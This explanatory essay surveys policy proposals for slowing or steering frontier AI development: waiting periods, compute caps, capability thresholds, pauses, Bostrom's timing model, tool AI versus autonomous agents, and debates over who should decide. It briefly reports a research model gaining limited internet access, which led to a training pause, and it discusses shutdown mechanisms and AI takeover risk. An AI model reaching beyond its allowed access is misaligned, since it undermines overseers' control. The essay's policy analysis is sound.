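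Others doubt that Amodei means it. After Anthropic suggested a worldwide mechanism to slow or pause AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down". In November the company did accept two small delays of its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off part of the training of its next model. The company also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

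### Inspectors and waiting periods

*Embedded evaluators* are outside inspectors with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic has given this kind of access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

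Evaluators can support a slowdown, though they can't bring one about by themselves. A company that slows down will want to know whether its rivals have done the same, and an evaluator who works on site at a rival is more likely to notice if it hasn't.

A *waiting period* slows development directly. Under Amodei's proposed law, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could make the period much longer. He calls this a "control rod", after the rods that keep the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control.

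Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the project's latest model separately, looking at superintelligence. They found these delays:

| | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automatable (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
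|---|---|---|---|
| **60- to 90-day wait** | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| **14-day wait** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The delays are short because researchers keep working during the wait with the best model they already have, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

The delay still adds up to more than one waiting period because researchers work more slowly with older models, and the same rule slows them more when AI improves faster. Suppose, as a simplification, that each new generation of models doubles the speed of research. If a generation takes six months and researchers have to use models that are two months old, they are a third of a generation behind and work at about 79% of full speed. If a generation takes only two months, they are a whole generation behind and work at half speed.

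Anthropic's other delay, which postponed *pretraining* (the first stage of building a model) by at least six weeks, has much less effect. Lifland's median estimate is that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods and existing models in the meantime, so the postponement delays only one part of the work on the next model.

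Lifland assumed that the 60- to 90-day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, an assumption he calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by upgrading in many small steps.

The figures are also medians of wide distributions, so about half of the simulated futures had longer delays and half had shorter ones. AI has not yet taken over AI research completely, so modellers have to guess how much research will speed up as AI improves and how much a shortage of compute will slow it. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

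Even so, Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals in their current form wouldn't provide the extra year or two he hopes for. A longer wait before companies use new models for research would help. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes one example, in which the AI Futures Project suggested that companies do their research with models nine months behind the best.

### Limiting the compute for research

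*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting how much of its compute a company may use to make AI more capable. The company would log every job that runs on its chips, sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. In the paper's example, a company starts with 64% of its compute going to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. After the change, about a fifth goes to capabilities research and 51% to serving customers.

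*Agreements Have a Clock* roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway recursive self-improvement by a year. That is much longer than the waiting period would achieve, but it may seem short for such a deep cut. The delay is limited because extra compute brings diminishing returns. The paper assumes that the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, so a company needs four times the compute to go twice as fast, and cutting capabilities research from 64% of compute to 16% would only halve its pace.

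Sorting the jobs would be hard, because an experiment that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful. Larsen and Dean would count any such experiment as capabilities research. That closes a loophole, but it might also discourage some of the safety work that pacing is supposed to make time for. They would also track customers' conversations that the company later uses for training. They admit that many cases are borderline and aren't very confident in any one detail.

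A waiting period would need the same kind of audit. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could obey almost any restriction on the compute inspectors know about and break it on compute they don't know about. He and a colleague find in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) that caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Politics aside, they would use both, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect in the long run.

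Companies could also put more compute into safety research without slowing AI. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator that moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly in the early stages, while capabilities research continues as before. In the model, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. The best rule he tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

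These results describe a scenario in which more compute reliably produces more knowledge about safety. If researchers are short of ideas or time, extra chips won't help them as much. Larsen and Dean don't expect their own year of delay to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up a more lasting policy.

### Evidence before the next step

Amodei is more attracted to thresholds. Companies could develop AI freely until a model reached certain capabilities, and a government could then block its training or use unless safety and security had improved to match. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, described an earlier, voluntary version. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model failed, its developer would pause and alert the others, who would pause related work too. They would resume once they had adequate precautions.

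A threshold is appealing because it sacrifices little if AI turns out to be harmless. But somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. A company might present a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that its system is safe, and officials would have to judge it under pressure from a company with billions of dollars at stake. Lifland thinks governments should have the power to block a model, because companies can't be trusted to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. But he expects endless disputes, because nobody knows much about assessing these risks, and he prefers to start by limiting compute, which auditors can at least count.

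The AI Futures Project has also suggested directly limiting each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, for example to 1% a month. This is less strict than it sounds, because a company that used its full allowance every month would have an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. If five companies did so independently, the chance that at least one caused a catastrophe would be 45%. Regulators would also have to tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk, which they can't yet do reliably.

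OpenAI's leaders have suggested tying thresholds to something easier to measure. On 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring this by *perplexity*, which is how well a model predicts text, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

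To calculate perplexity, researchers give a language model a text it hasn't seen before. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. If the model gave each of them a probability of 1/20, its perplexity is 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. If it gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity over those two words is 4. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

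A company can measure perplexity early, before anyone uses the model for work, and without a panel of experts to interpret an argument. Perplexity also seems to reflect the recent acceleration. Using OpenAI's data, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

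Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for succeeding. This training can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it any better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models. It might also raise its model's perplexity on purpose, perhaps by leaving text that resembles the test out of the training data. These problems would matter less if companies used perplexity only as an early warning, since they would have less to gain by cheating.

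### Stopping

OpenAI has shown that a leading company can pause some of its training. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reports that it now runs frontier training without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

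OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep training and stopped anyway, so a company can refuse to continue in practice. But the pauses don't show what its rivals would do. OpenAI stopped to fix its own safeguards, and it didn't make its restart depend on anyone else stopping. Eleven days was also too short for a competitor to gain much or for investors to lose patience, and a year-long pause might go very differently.

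The AI researcher Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that one company could pause to find out what the others would do. It would stop training more capable models, define the pause however suited its own organisation, and move the affected staff to alignment and products. If the others didn't follow, it would start again. In an assurance game, where each company would rather slow down if its rivals do, this might work better than a promise because the others could see that it had already stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, the others would keep racing, but the first company would lose only the time it spent waiting.

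Some people propose that each company promise to pause if the others do. Irving objects that such a promise requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which he thinks they rarely do. His own plan doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because if a rival announced a half-hearted pause, the first company would still have to decide whether that counted.

Lifland and his colleagues want a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations for an international agreement to slow down. They think a pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would have American companies resume research, as slowly as the companies could without losing the race.

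They differ from Amodei mainly over how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could make a great difference. Lifland expects to need many years, even with AI doing much of the safety research, and the United States' lead over China is shorter than that. A strict cap on research compute might gain roughly enough time if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, no American measure can gain enough on its own.

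In March, Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, analysed the general problem in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026). He uses the term *capability restraint* for the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. He argues that making each new level of AI safe takes time, and that if people don't have enough time before the next level, they may all die. This remains true even if AI does most of the safety research. In his view, someone who accepts that this situation could realistically arise but opposes restraint is in effect saying "our plan is to die" if it does.

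This is a stronger argument for being able to slow down than for slowing down now. People who disagree about today's risk could still agree on developing that ability, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". He isn't sure the ability would last long, because better algorithms would keep making any compute outside the controls more powerful.

Carlsmith also worries that restraint could do harm even if it succeeded in slowing AI development. It could give authoritarian governments an advantage, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. The simplest form of restraint is to order everyone to stop, but eventually someone has to do safety research and decide when development may continue. An international body with that job might need access to every participating country's secrets, and it could leave very few people in control of AI. A company or government that wants a process for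 slowing development therefore has to consider who would control that process.

### Lives lost to delay

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that superintelligence could prevent a large share of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The second figure is how long people would live if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Suppose that launching superintelligence now has a probability *x* of killing everyone. Average life expectancy still rises if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. This doesn't mean that such a risk would be acceptable. The result also depends heavily on the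 1,400 years, and if superintelligence gave people 60 years instead, the limit would be 33%.

Someone with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in any one year, so delaying the launch of advanced AI by another year is worthwhile for them if it raises their chance of surviving the launch by more than about 2.5% in relative terms. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by a fifth each year. The first year of waiting raises the chance of survival from 80% to 84%, a relative improvement of 5%. The fourth year improves it by only 2.3%, so the best time to launch is after about three years.

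Bostrom tries many assumptions about the starting risk and the rate of safety progress, and the best delay is usually less than ten years. A long delay gains little if safety progress is very fast, because most of the benefit comes early, or if it is very slow, because waiting hardly helps. He often finds it best to advance quickly to the verge of superintelligence and pause there briefly, which fits Amodei's view that a slowdown in 2023 would have come too early. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

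This reasoning favours the waiting period. The 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock estimate would give the average person a bit less than a 1% chance of dying before superintelligence arrived. The delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point. Bostrom's argument is a much better objection to a ban lasting several decades.

The mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes the calculation in *Full speed ahead!* because it counts only people alive now. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves future generations to later work. In a 2003 paper that did include them, he found that even very long delays could in theory be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Häggström also doubts that many people would accept a substantial chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000, and objects that Bostrom never mentions their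 consent.

### Stored-up compute

If companies paused their research but kept building data centres, they would have far more compute at the end of the pause than at the beginning. They could then use it to make up much of the lost time.

A pause may delay advanced AI by less than its own length if chips keep accumulating in the meantime. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a scenario in which AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year, which is enough to double the pace of research even before counting the help from better AI. By these figures, if the companies paused for a year at the start while chips kept arriving as before, and then put the usual share of them into research, they would finish about 11 months after resuming. That is only about five months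 later than if they had never paused. After a two-year pause, they would finish in six and a half months, about a year later than without one.

A fast final stretch of AI development would be dangerous in itself because everyone would have less time to notice problems and adapt. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that halting AI and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder. He is more sympathetic to pacing, which spreads the same progress over a longer period, but complains that nobody has settled what it would involve.

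Safety researchers could make good use of the year-long pause, and by the end they would have four times as much compute. An agreement could also limit the number of new chips. A cap on research compute, if it stays in force, avoids a sudden release of compute into research because new chips serve customers instead of accumulating until research resumes. But a company that broke the cap could quickly switch a huge number of chips to research, so auditors would have to detect the breach quickly.

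### Rivals and investors

A developer that slows down may lose its lead to a less careful rival. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. This is probably too pessimistic if rivals also slow down, though by less, as they do in Gan's model of the race. But the company that paused would still bear most of the loss.

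Between countries, the objection depends on what the lead consists of. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than a research lead of a few months. Epoch AI's figures suggest a ratio closer to seven. As AI takes over more work, a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and workers, and would still have that advantage after a delay of a few months. Parrack recognises that the argument would weaken if China pooled its compute while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls failed.

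Slowing American AI might also slow Chinese AI. AI Futures Project points out that Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones and could steal American methods, and that they would gain less from either if American AI improved more slowly. This helps to justify a delay of several months. It is a weaker justification for the many years that Lifland thinks necessary, which is why he wants an agreement with China.

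Another objection is that a pause might be impossible to end. The pseudonymous blogger wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI is advancing quickly only because investors keep putting in more money, which they do only while the momentum lasts. In wolajacy's view, a pause would scare them away, AI would then advance no faster than chips improve, and people might never build superintelligence. A lot of money does depend on speed. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running for years.

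Katja Grace finds it hard to understand the fear that a pause in AI development would become permanent. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she compares it to a person on fire not wanting the flames put out in case he can never get warm again. If superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it, and investors would have the same reasons to invest as before. Restarting might still take years, which would hurt anyone counting on AI to cure them.

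Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced small delays, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Investors' reaction to delays of a few days or weeks is weak evidence of how they would react to a year's halt.

The warnings that a pause would drive investors away and that stored-up compute would allow a sudden jump afterwards also weaken each other. If investors left, companies would buy fewer chips, leaving less compute for a jump. If companies kept buying as many chips, investment would have survived. A cap on research compute is less likely than a full pause to frighten investors, because companies could sell the compute they no longer used for research.

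## Whether societies can change which kinds of AI are built

Even people who doubt that anyone can slow AI down much may hope to change its direction, because companies have to decide what to build whatever the pace of development. A company could spend its research budget on agents that take over a whole job, on tools that help someone do the job better, or on software that finds security holes before criminals do.

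Bostrom proposed this kind of steering in 2002 and called it "differential technological development". He thought people probably couldn't prevent a profitable technology, but could affect how soon each technology arrives and perhaps in what order. *Differential technological development* quotes his 2019 description of the aim, which is to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from nature or from other technologies. According to *Differential progress*, he offered the strategy as an alternative to slowing all technology, which would delay the protective inventions too.

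The order in which technologies arrive matters even if they all arrive eventually. Suppose AI that can design a dangerous virus arrives in 2030, and cheap filters and sensors that would stop the virus from spreading arrive in 2034. People are then exposed for four years. If they delay the AI by one year and develop the filters two years sooner, they are exposed for only one year, although they have the same technologies by 2034 either way. Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability allows for this, because it sets no dates. Barnett and colleagues think the order of inventions is roughly fixed too, which leaves much less room for such changes.

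### Faster defences, or no autonomous general AI

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) turns Bostrom's idea into a list of things to build. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version *defensive acceleration*. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, without giving more power to a central authority. 80,000 Hours reports that the startup incubator Entrepreneur First had already launched a programme inspired by his earlier essay on the subject.

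Buterin illustrates the idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Air filters are already slowing the spread, and a pocket tester can detect the virus in a single breath. Only 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home when they are infected, but that is enough to keep each case from causing more than one new case on average, and the pandemic is over in two months. He wants the defences to be decentralised because he expects that when attack is easy, somebody will offer to protect everyone and then stay in charge. He also thinks central authorities are often dangerous themselves.

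The objection Buterin found most compelling is that there isn't enough time. If AI matches people within three years and superintelligence follows three years later, most buildings won't have the filters by then. His answer is to make people pay for the harm their AI does. He particularly likes making users liable, because they would then want AI that keeps responding to their wishes rather than acting on its own. He would also consider making companies liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it.

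If liability were not enough, Buterin would want a way to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two. To make this possible, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an authorisation every week. The authorisation would cover every chip or none, so a government could not easily exempt its own army. Buterin regards both measures as stopgaps, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

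*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) puts more weight on a prohibition. Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to forbid AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and more capable than people. He would allow *tool AI*, which lacks at least one of these features. AlphaGo, for instance, plays the board game Go better than any human but can't do anything else. Systems with two of the features would need careful management.

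*Engineering the future*, the essay's chapter on tools, adds that people should make the key decisions themselves and that any autonomous system should come with a guarantee. The guarantee would include a number for how likely the system is to fail and a reason to believe it. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down, but in 2025 such proofs were practical only for short programs and simple properties.

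Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by stopping at AI tools, because human biologists with powerful AI could do much of what an artificial biologist would. He accepts that some cures would come later and calls this "a real cost". He also expects AI tools to displace a huge number of workers, though fewer than autonomous AI would.

Buterin and Aguirre both prefer tools to autonomous agents, but they disagree about how long restraint can last. Buterin thinks that whoever finds a deniable way to cheat will eventually get ahead, so he relies mainly on having good defences by then. That only works against threats that defenders can beat. Aguirre's ban would have to be enforced like a speed limit, and the line between tools and agents is hard to police because a model that only answers questions becomes an agent once somebody writes a short program that carries out its answers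 and feeds back the results.

The ban would also be more disruptive now. In his March 2025 essay, Aguirre wrote that people were still closely involved in what most AI systems did. By June 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the major AI companies, and many customers were paying for agents. A government that drew the line strictly might have to take away products that people use every day. In May 2026, Aguirre was still arguing for tools, along with liability and limits on access, in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* (2026).

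### Assisting workers or replacing them

The economist Daron Acemoglu is more concerned about work. After an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he wrote in Project Syndicate that AI could complement human abilities but "is developing in a different direction". He has long argued that companies can use a new technology either to take tasks away from workers or to make workers better at their tasks and give them new ones. An AI system might replace a technician, for example, or it might help an ordinary electrician diagnose faults that used to need a specialist. Both kinds of system could be profitable, and researchers who work on one have less time for the other.

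On this view, the kind of AI that companies build depends partly on prices and taxes. Suppose a clerk costs a company $50,000 a year and software that does the same job costs $55,000. If taxes add 25% to the cost of the clerk and 5% to that of the software, the clerk costs $62,500 and the software costs $57,750. The company buys the software, although the clerk would be cheaper if the government taxed both at the same rate.

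Research funding and professional norms also affect which kinds of AI are built. A government could fund tools that help nurses or teachers, which might be useful without being very profitable. If AI researchers admire whoever builds a machine that beats people at a test, they will tend to build machines that imitate people. They might build different machines if they instead awarded a prize for the one that most improved a person's score.

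Barnett and colleagues agree that AI assists people at present, but they think that's only because it can't yet do the whole job. Once it can, they think, a person who has to take part in every task will hold it back. If the software in the example cost $5,000 instead of $55,000, the government would have to tax it at 900% to make it as expensive as an untaxed clerk. Chess offers some support for their view. For some years after a computer beat the world champion, a strong player working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but today's chess programs are so good that a human partner adds very little.

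Drago expects the threat of automation to create a market for tools that help people keep their jobs. He also hopes that AI researchers will choose to build such tools. So few people can advance the frontier of AI that Meta reportedly offered one of them a billion dollars and raised the offer when he refused. Their scarcity gives them influence, but only if many of them want the same thing.

Comparing places that have equally capable AI but different incentives would test the argument better than watching whether companies replace more workers, since Acemoglu would expect that too under present incentives. Suppose one country taxed software and labour alike. If its companies went on buying tools for their workers long after AI could do the whole job, the evidence would favour Acemoglu. If they merely automated a few years later than companies in neighbouring countries, it would favour Barnett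 and colleagues. It would also help to know in which jobs an expert with AI still does better than AI alone, and whether that advantage is shrinking. Frontier AI is too new for a comparison over many years, but economists have studied how incentives affect invention in an older industry.

### Fuel prices and car patents

*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) tests whether expensive fuel leads the car industry to invent cleaner cars. It counts patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean, and patents on internal combustion engines as dirty. To exclude trivial inventions, it uses only those patented in all three of Europe, Japan and the United States. The main analysis covers 3,412 patent holders, mostly companies, from 1986 to 2005.

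The researchers compared companies that faced different changes in fuel prices in the same year, because too many other things change between years of cheap and expensive fuel. Companies faced different changes because fuel taxes differ between countries and companies sell in different places. The researchers judged where each company expected to sell from the patents it had taken out before 1986. For a company with 20 earlier patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, American fuel prices counted twice as much as German ones, before an adjustment for the size of each economy.

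A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones. The estimate for clean patents is quite uncertain, since its standard error implies a range of roughly 2% to 18%. Public research funding had no detectable effect, which surprised Aghion and colleagues.

Companies also tended to continue in the direction they had already taken. A company with a 10% larger stock of dirty patents went on to file between 5% and 6% more dirty patents, but only 1.4% more clean ones. A company also filed 2.7% more clean patents when other companies' stock of clean patents was 10% larger in the countries where its inventors worked. An early push can therefore achieve more than its immediate effect, because each clean invention makes the next one more likely.

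*Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies* (Rozendaal and Vollebergh, 2025) studied the later period from 2000 to 2016 and also examined legal limits on cars' fuel use and carbon emissions. Earlier researchers had found that such limits didn't encourage clean inventions. Rozendaal and Vollebergh argue that most of those limits were too lax to matter, and that the earlier researchers ignored how much time manufacturers had to meet them. They instead measured how fast the average manufacturer had to improve to meet the limits by the deadline, and found that strict limits strongly encouraged research on electric and hydrogen cars.

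However, they found no evidence that the limits or fuel taxes reduced research on combustion engines. Bostrom's strategy requires both speeding up good technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, but these policies seem to have done only the first. Rozendaal and Vollebergh also note that manufacturers can meet a mild limit by selling smaller cars or using technology they already have. Similarly, an AI company might respond to a mild rule about human control by adding an "approve" button, which users would soon click without reading the request.

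These studies are good evidence that governments can redirect invention, at least in an industry where the two kinds of product compete for the same buyers. They are harder to apply to AI, because the same technology can serve opposing uses. A patent for an electric motor is easy to distinguish from a patent for a piston, but one general-purpose model can assist a doctor or replace her, and the ability to find security holes is as useful to a thief as to a bank. A tax on models would discourage both kinds of use. Research that improves a model usually improves it for both, whereas clean inventions in the car industry mostly led to more clean inventions.

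A government that wanted to steer AI would therefore have to focus on how people use the models. It could tax software that replaces workers, if officials could identify it, or hold companies liable when they let agents act unsupervised. The order in which people get access also matters. For example, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos gave defenders a head start with the same model attackers would have wanted.

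### How a head start can last

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use *light-water reactors*, which use ordinary water as a coolant. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to NEI Magazine. But the US Navy had already done a great deal of work on light-water reactors for its submarines. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that this head start largely explains why they took over the market, even though many experts considered other designs better.

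A design that starts out more expensive can beat a cheaper one whenever a technology improves with use. Suppose the cost of a reactor falls by 20% each time the number built doubles. The first reactor of design A costs 100, and the first of design B would cost 80. If a navy has already paid for eight of design A, the ninth costs about 49, so a power company that needs one reactor will choose A. Each purchase makes A cheaper. But if someone had covered the extra cost of the first four B reactors over A, about 54 in total, the fifth would have cost 48, and companies would have chosen B from then on without any help.

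Drago thinks governments did something like this for renewable energy. They subsidised it while it couldn't compete with coal and oil, and it eventually became cheap enough to compete without the subsidies. A subsidy for AI that assists workers might work the same way if such tools improve with use, but it would be wasted if Barnett and colleagues are right that full automation will always end up cheaper.

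*Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) says that light-water reactors blocked designs that were safer and more economical. This may be true, but it is hard to prove, because nobody built enough of the other designs to find out how good they could have become. A claim that companies have locked themselves into the wrong kind of AI will be hard to prove for the same reason.

A reactor runs for decades, while a company may replace its AI model within months, so a poor choice of model should do less lasting damage. But the changes people make around the models may last longer. A company that has dismissed its junior staff, for example, can't easily get back the experts they would have become. Companies have good reason to build tools for workers as long as workers have money to spend, but Drago worries that if AI replaces enough workers, this market may shrink until the tools are too expensive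 to develop. If he is right, a government that waits for mass unemployment before subsidising such tools will act too late.

### Deciding before the effects are known

Acting early has its own problem, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. In 1900, a city could have planned its streets for something other than cars, but hardly anyone could have warned the planners that cars would cause smog.

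Buterin gives SB-1047, a 2024 California bill, as an example of an early rule that became outdated. It would have required safety tests for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model nearly as good as the best for about $6 million.

The historian Thomas Hughes used the term *technological momentum* to explain why technical systems become harder to change as they grow. People can shape a system fairly freely when it is small. As it grows, it acquires factories, trained staff, investors and regulations, and the people whose living depends on it try to keep it going. Hughes's idea is weaker than determinism, because people create the momentum and strong enough pressure can still change the system's direction.

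Both ideas apply when some AI companies decide, with every new model, whether to publish its weights. Z.ai did so with its hacking model. Aguirre warns that once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can remove most of its safeguards, and generally do. The company can easily change its mind until it publishes, but afterwards it can't recall any of the copies. Most technologies take decades to move from the easy stage of Collingridge's dilemma to the hard one, but a downloadable model can do so within hours.

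Z.ai did have some evidence about what would happen, because its model trailed the best closed ones and it could look at what people had already done with models of similar ability. That record probably understates the danger, since the owners of closed models can watch for misuse and cut people off. A developer can learn more by removing the safeguards itself before publication and testing what the model will then do. It can also offer the model through its own servers for a few months first. Collingridge favoured this sort of approach, which keeps a decision easy to reverse while people are still learning, but a company that waits may lose users to a rival that publishes sooner.

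The practice of publishing models builds up more momentum than any one model, which better ones soon replace. Startups base their products on free models, and university researchers study how they work. Governments that lost access to Anthropic's best models overnight in June 2026 have reason to want a model that no foreign official can switch off. As more people rely on these releases, governments will find it harder to stop the next one. Only the Chinese government could simply order Z.ai not to publish, although a hacker using Z.ai's model could attack people anywhere in the world.

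## Who is entitled to choose

Most people whom Z.ai's models might harm have no say in what the Chinese government does. People who talk about what "we" can choose tend to overlook this. The title of Marwala's article for United Nations University ends with "The Choice Is Ours", but nearly all the steps he recommends are for governments, companies and universities.

Being able to decide what happens with AI does not make someone entitled to decide it. Company leaders, customers, experts, national electorates and humanity as a whole all have some claim to decide, but there is a serious objection to each claim.

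### The people who run the companies

The heads of AI companies know more about their unreleased models than anyone outside the companies, and they can act within hours, while a legislature may take years. OpenAI did not need anyone's permission when it paused training in September 2026.

A company needs little justification for declining to train a model, because that decision mostly limits the company itself. It needs more justification for training a model that could endanger outsiders, because its shareholders can't accept that risk on their behalf.

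Karpf objects to letting Amodei set the pace because of what Anthropic stands to gain. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that every part of his September plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise any part that got in its way. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf replies that banks have supervisors only because the government requires them to, under threat of large fines. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects that an evaluator earning a fifth of what the staff earn would eventually apply for one. If evaluators earned as much as the staff, the money would come from people deeply invested in Anthropic. The arrangement reminds him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed.

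Amodei's November proposal partly addresses this, because it would write independent testing into law and let a government agency lengthen the waiting period. It doesn't address Karpf's broader complaint that the industry is designing its own regulation. A law can be good even if its author profits from it, but someone who doesn't profit from it should check it first.

Few Americans want company leaders to decide the course of AI. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 74% had little or no trust in them. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 and found that only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Even if the public is wrong about these leaders and they are honest and careful, letting them decide has a drawback, because the people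 they endanger can't remove them.

### Customers

Perhaps the public has already decided, since around a billion people use AI. Purchases are better evidence of what people want than their statements are, because buying something requires giving up money.

But someone who pays $20 a month for help with her emails has shown only that she thinks the help is worth $20. She can't buy today's model without helping to pay to train more powerful ones. The price also leaves out the danger to everyone else, much as a driver's fuel bill leaves out the time other drivers lose in the traffic he adds to.

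Many people both use AI and worry about it. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about a quarter of Americans use chatbots every day, yet a majority think AI is advancing too quickly. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that the polling company Gallup found more fear for the future in wealthy countries with many daily users. The heaviest users in Anthropic's survey were less worried than other people and much less inclined to slow AI down, but 74% of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of everyone surveyed.

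### Experts

Engineers, not passengers, decide whether an aeroplane is safe to fly, because they can find a crack in the wing that passengers would miss. AI researchers may likewise notice dangers that voters can't. In Anthropic's survey, 43% of respondents trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, more than twice as many as trusted the federal government. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that Americans trusted independent experts most to regulate AI.

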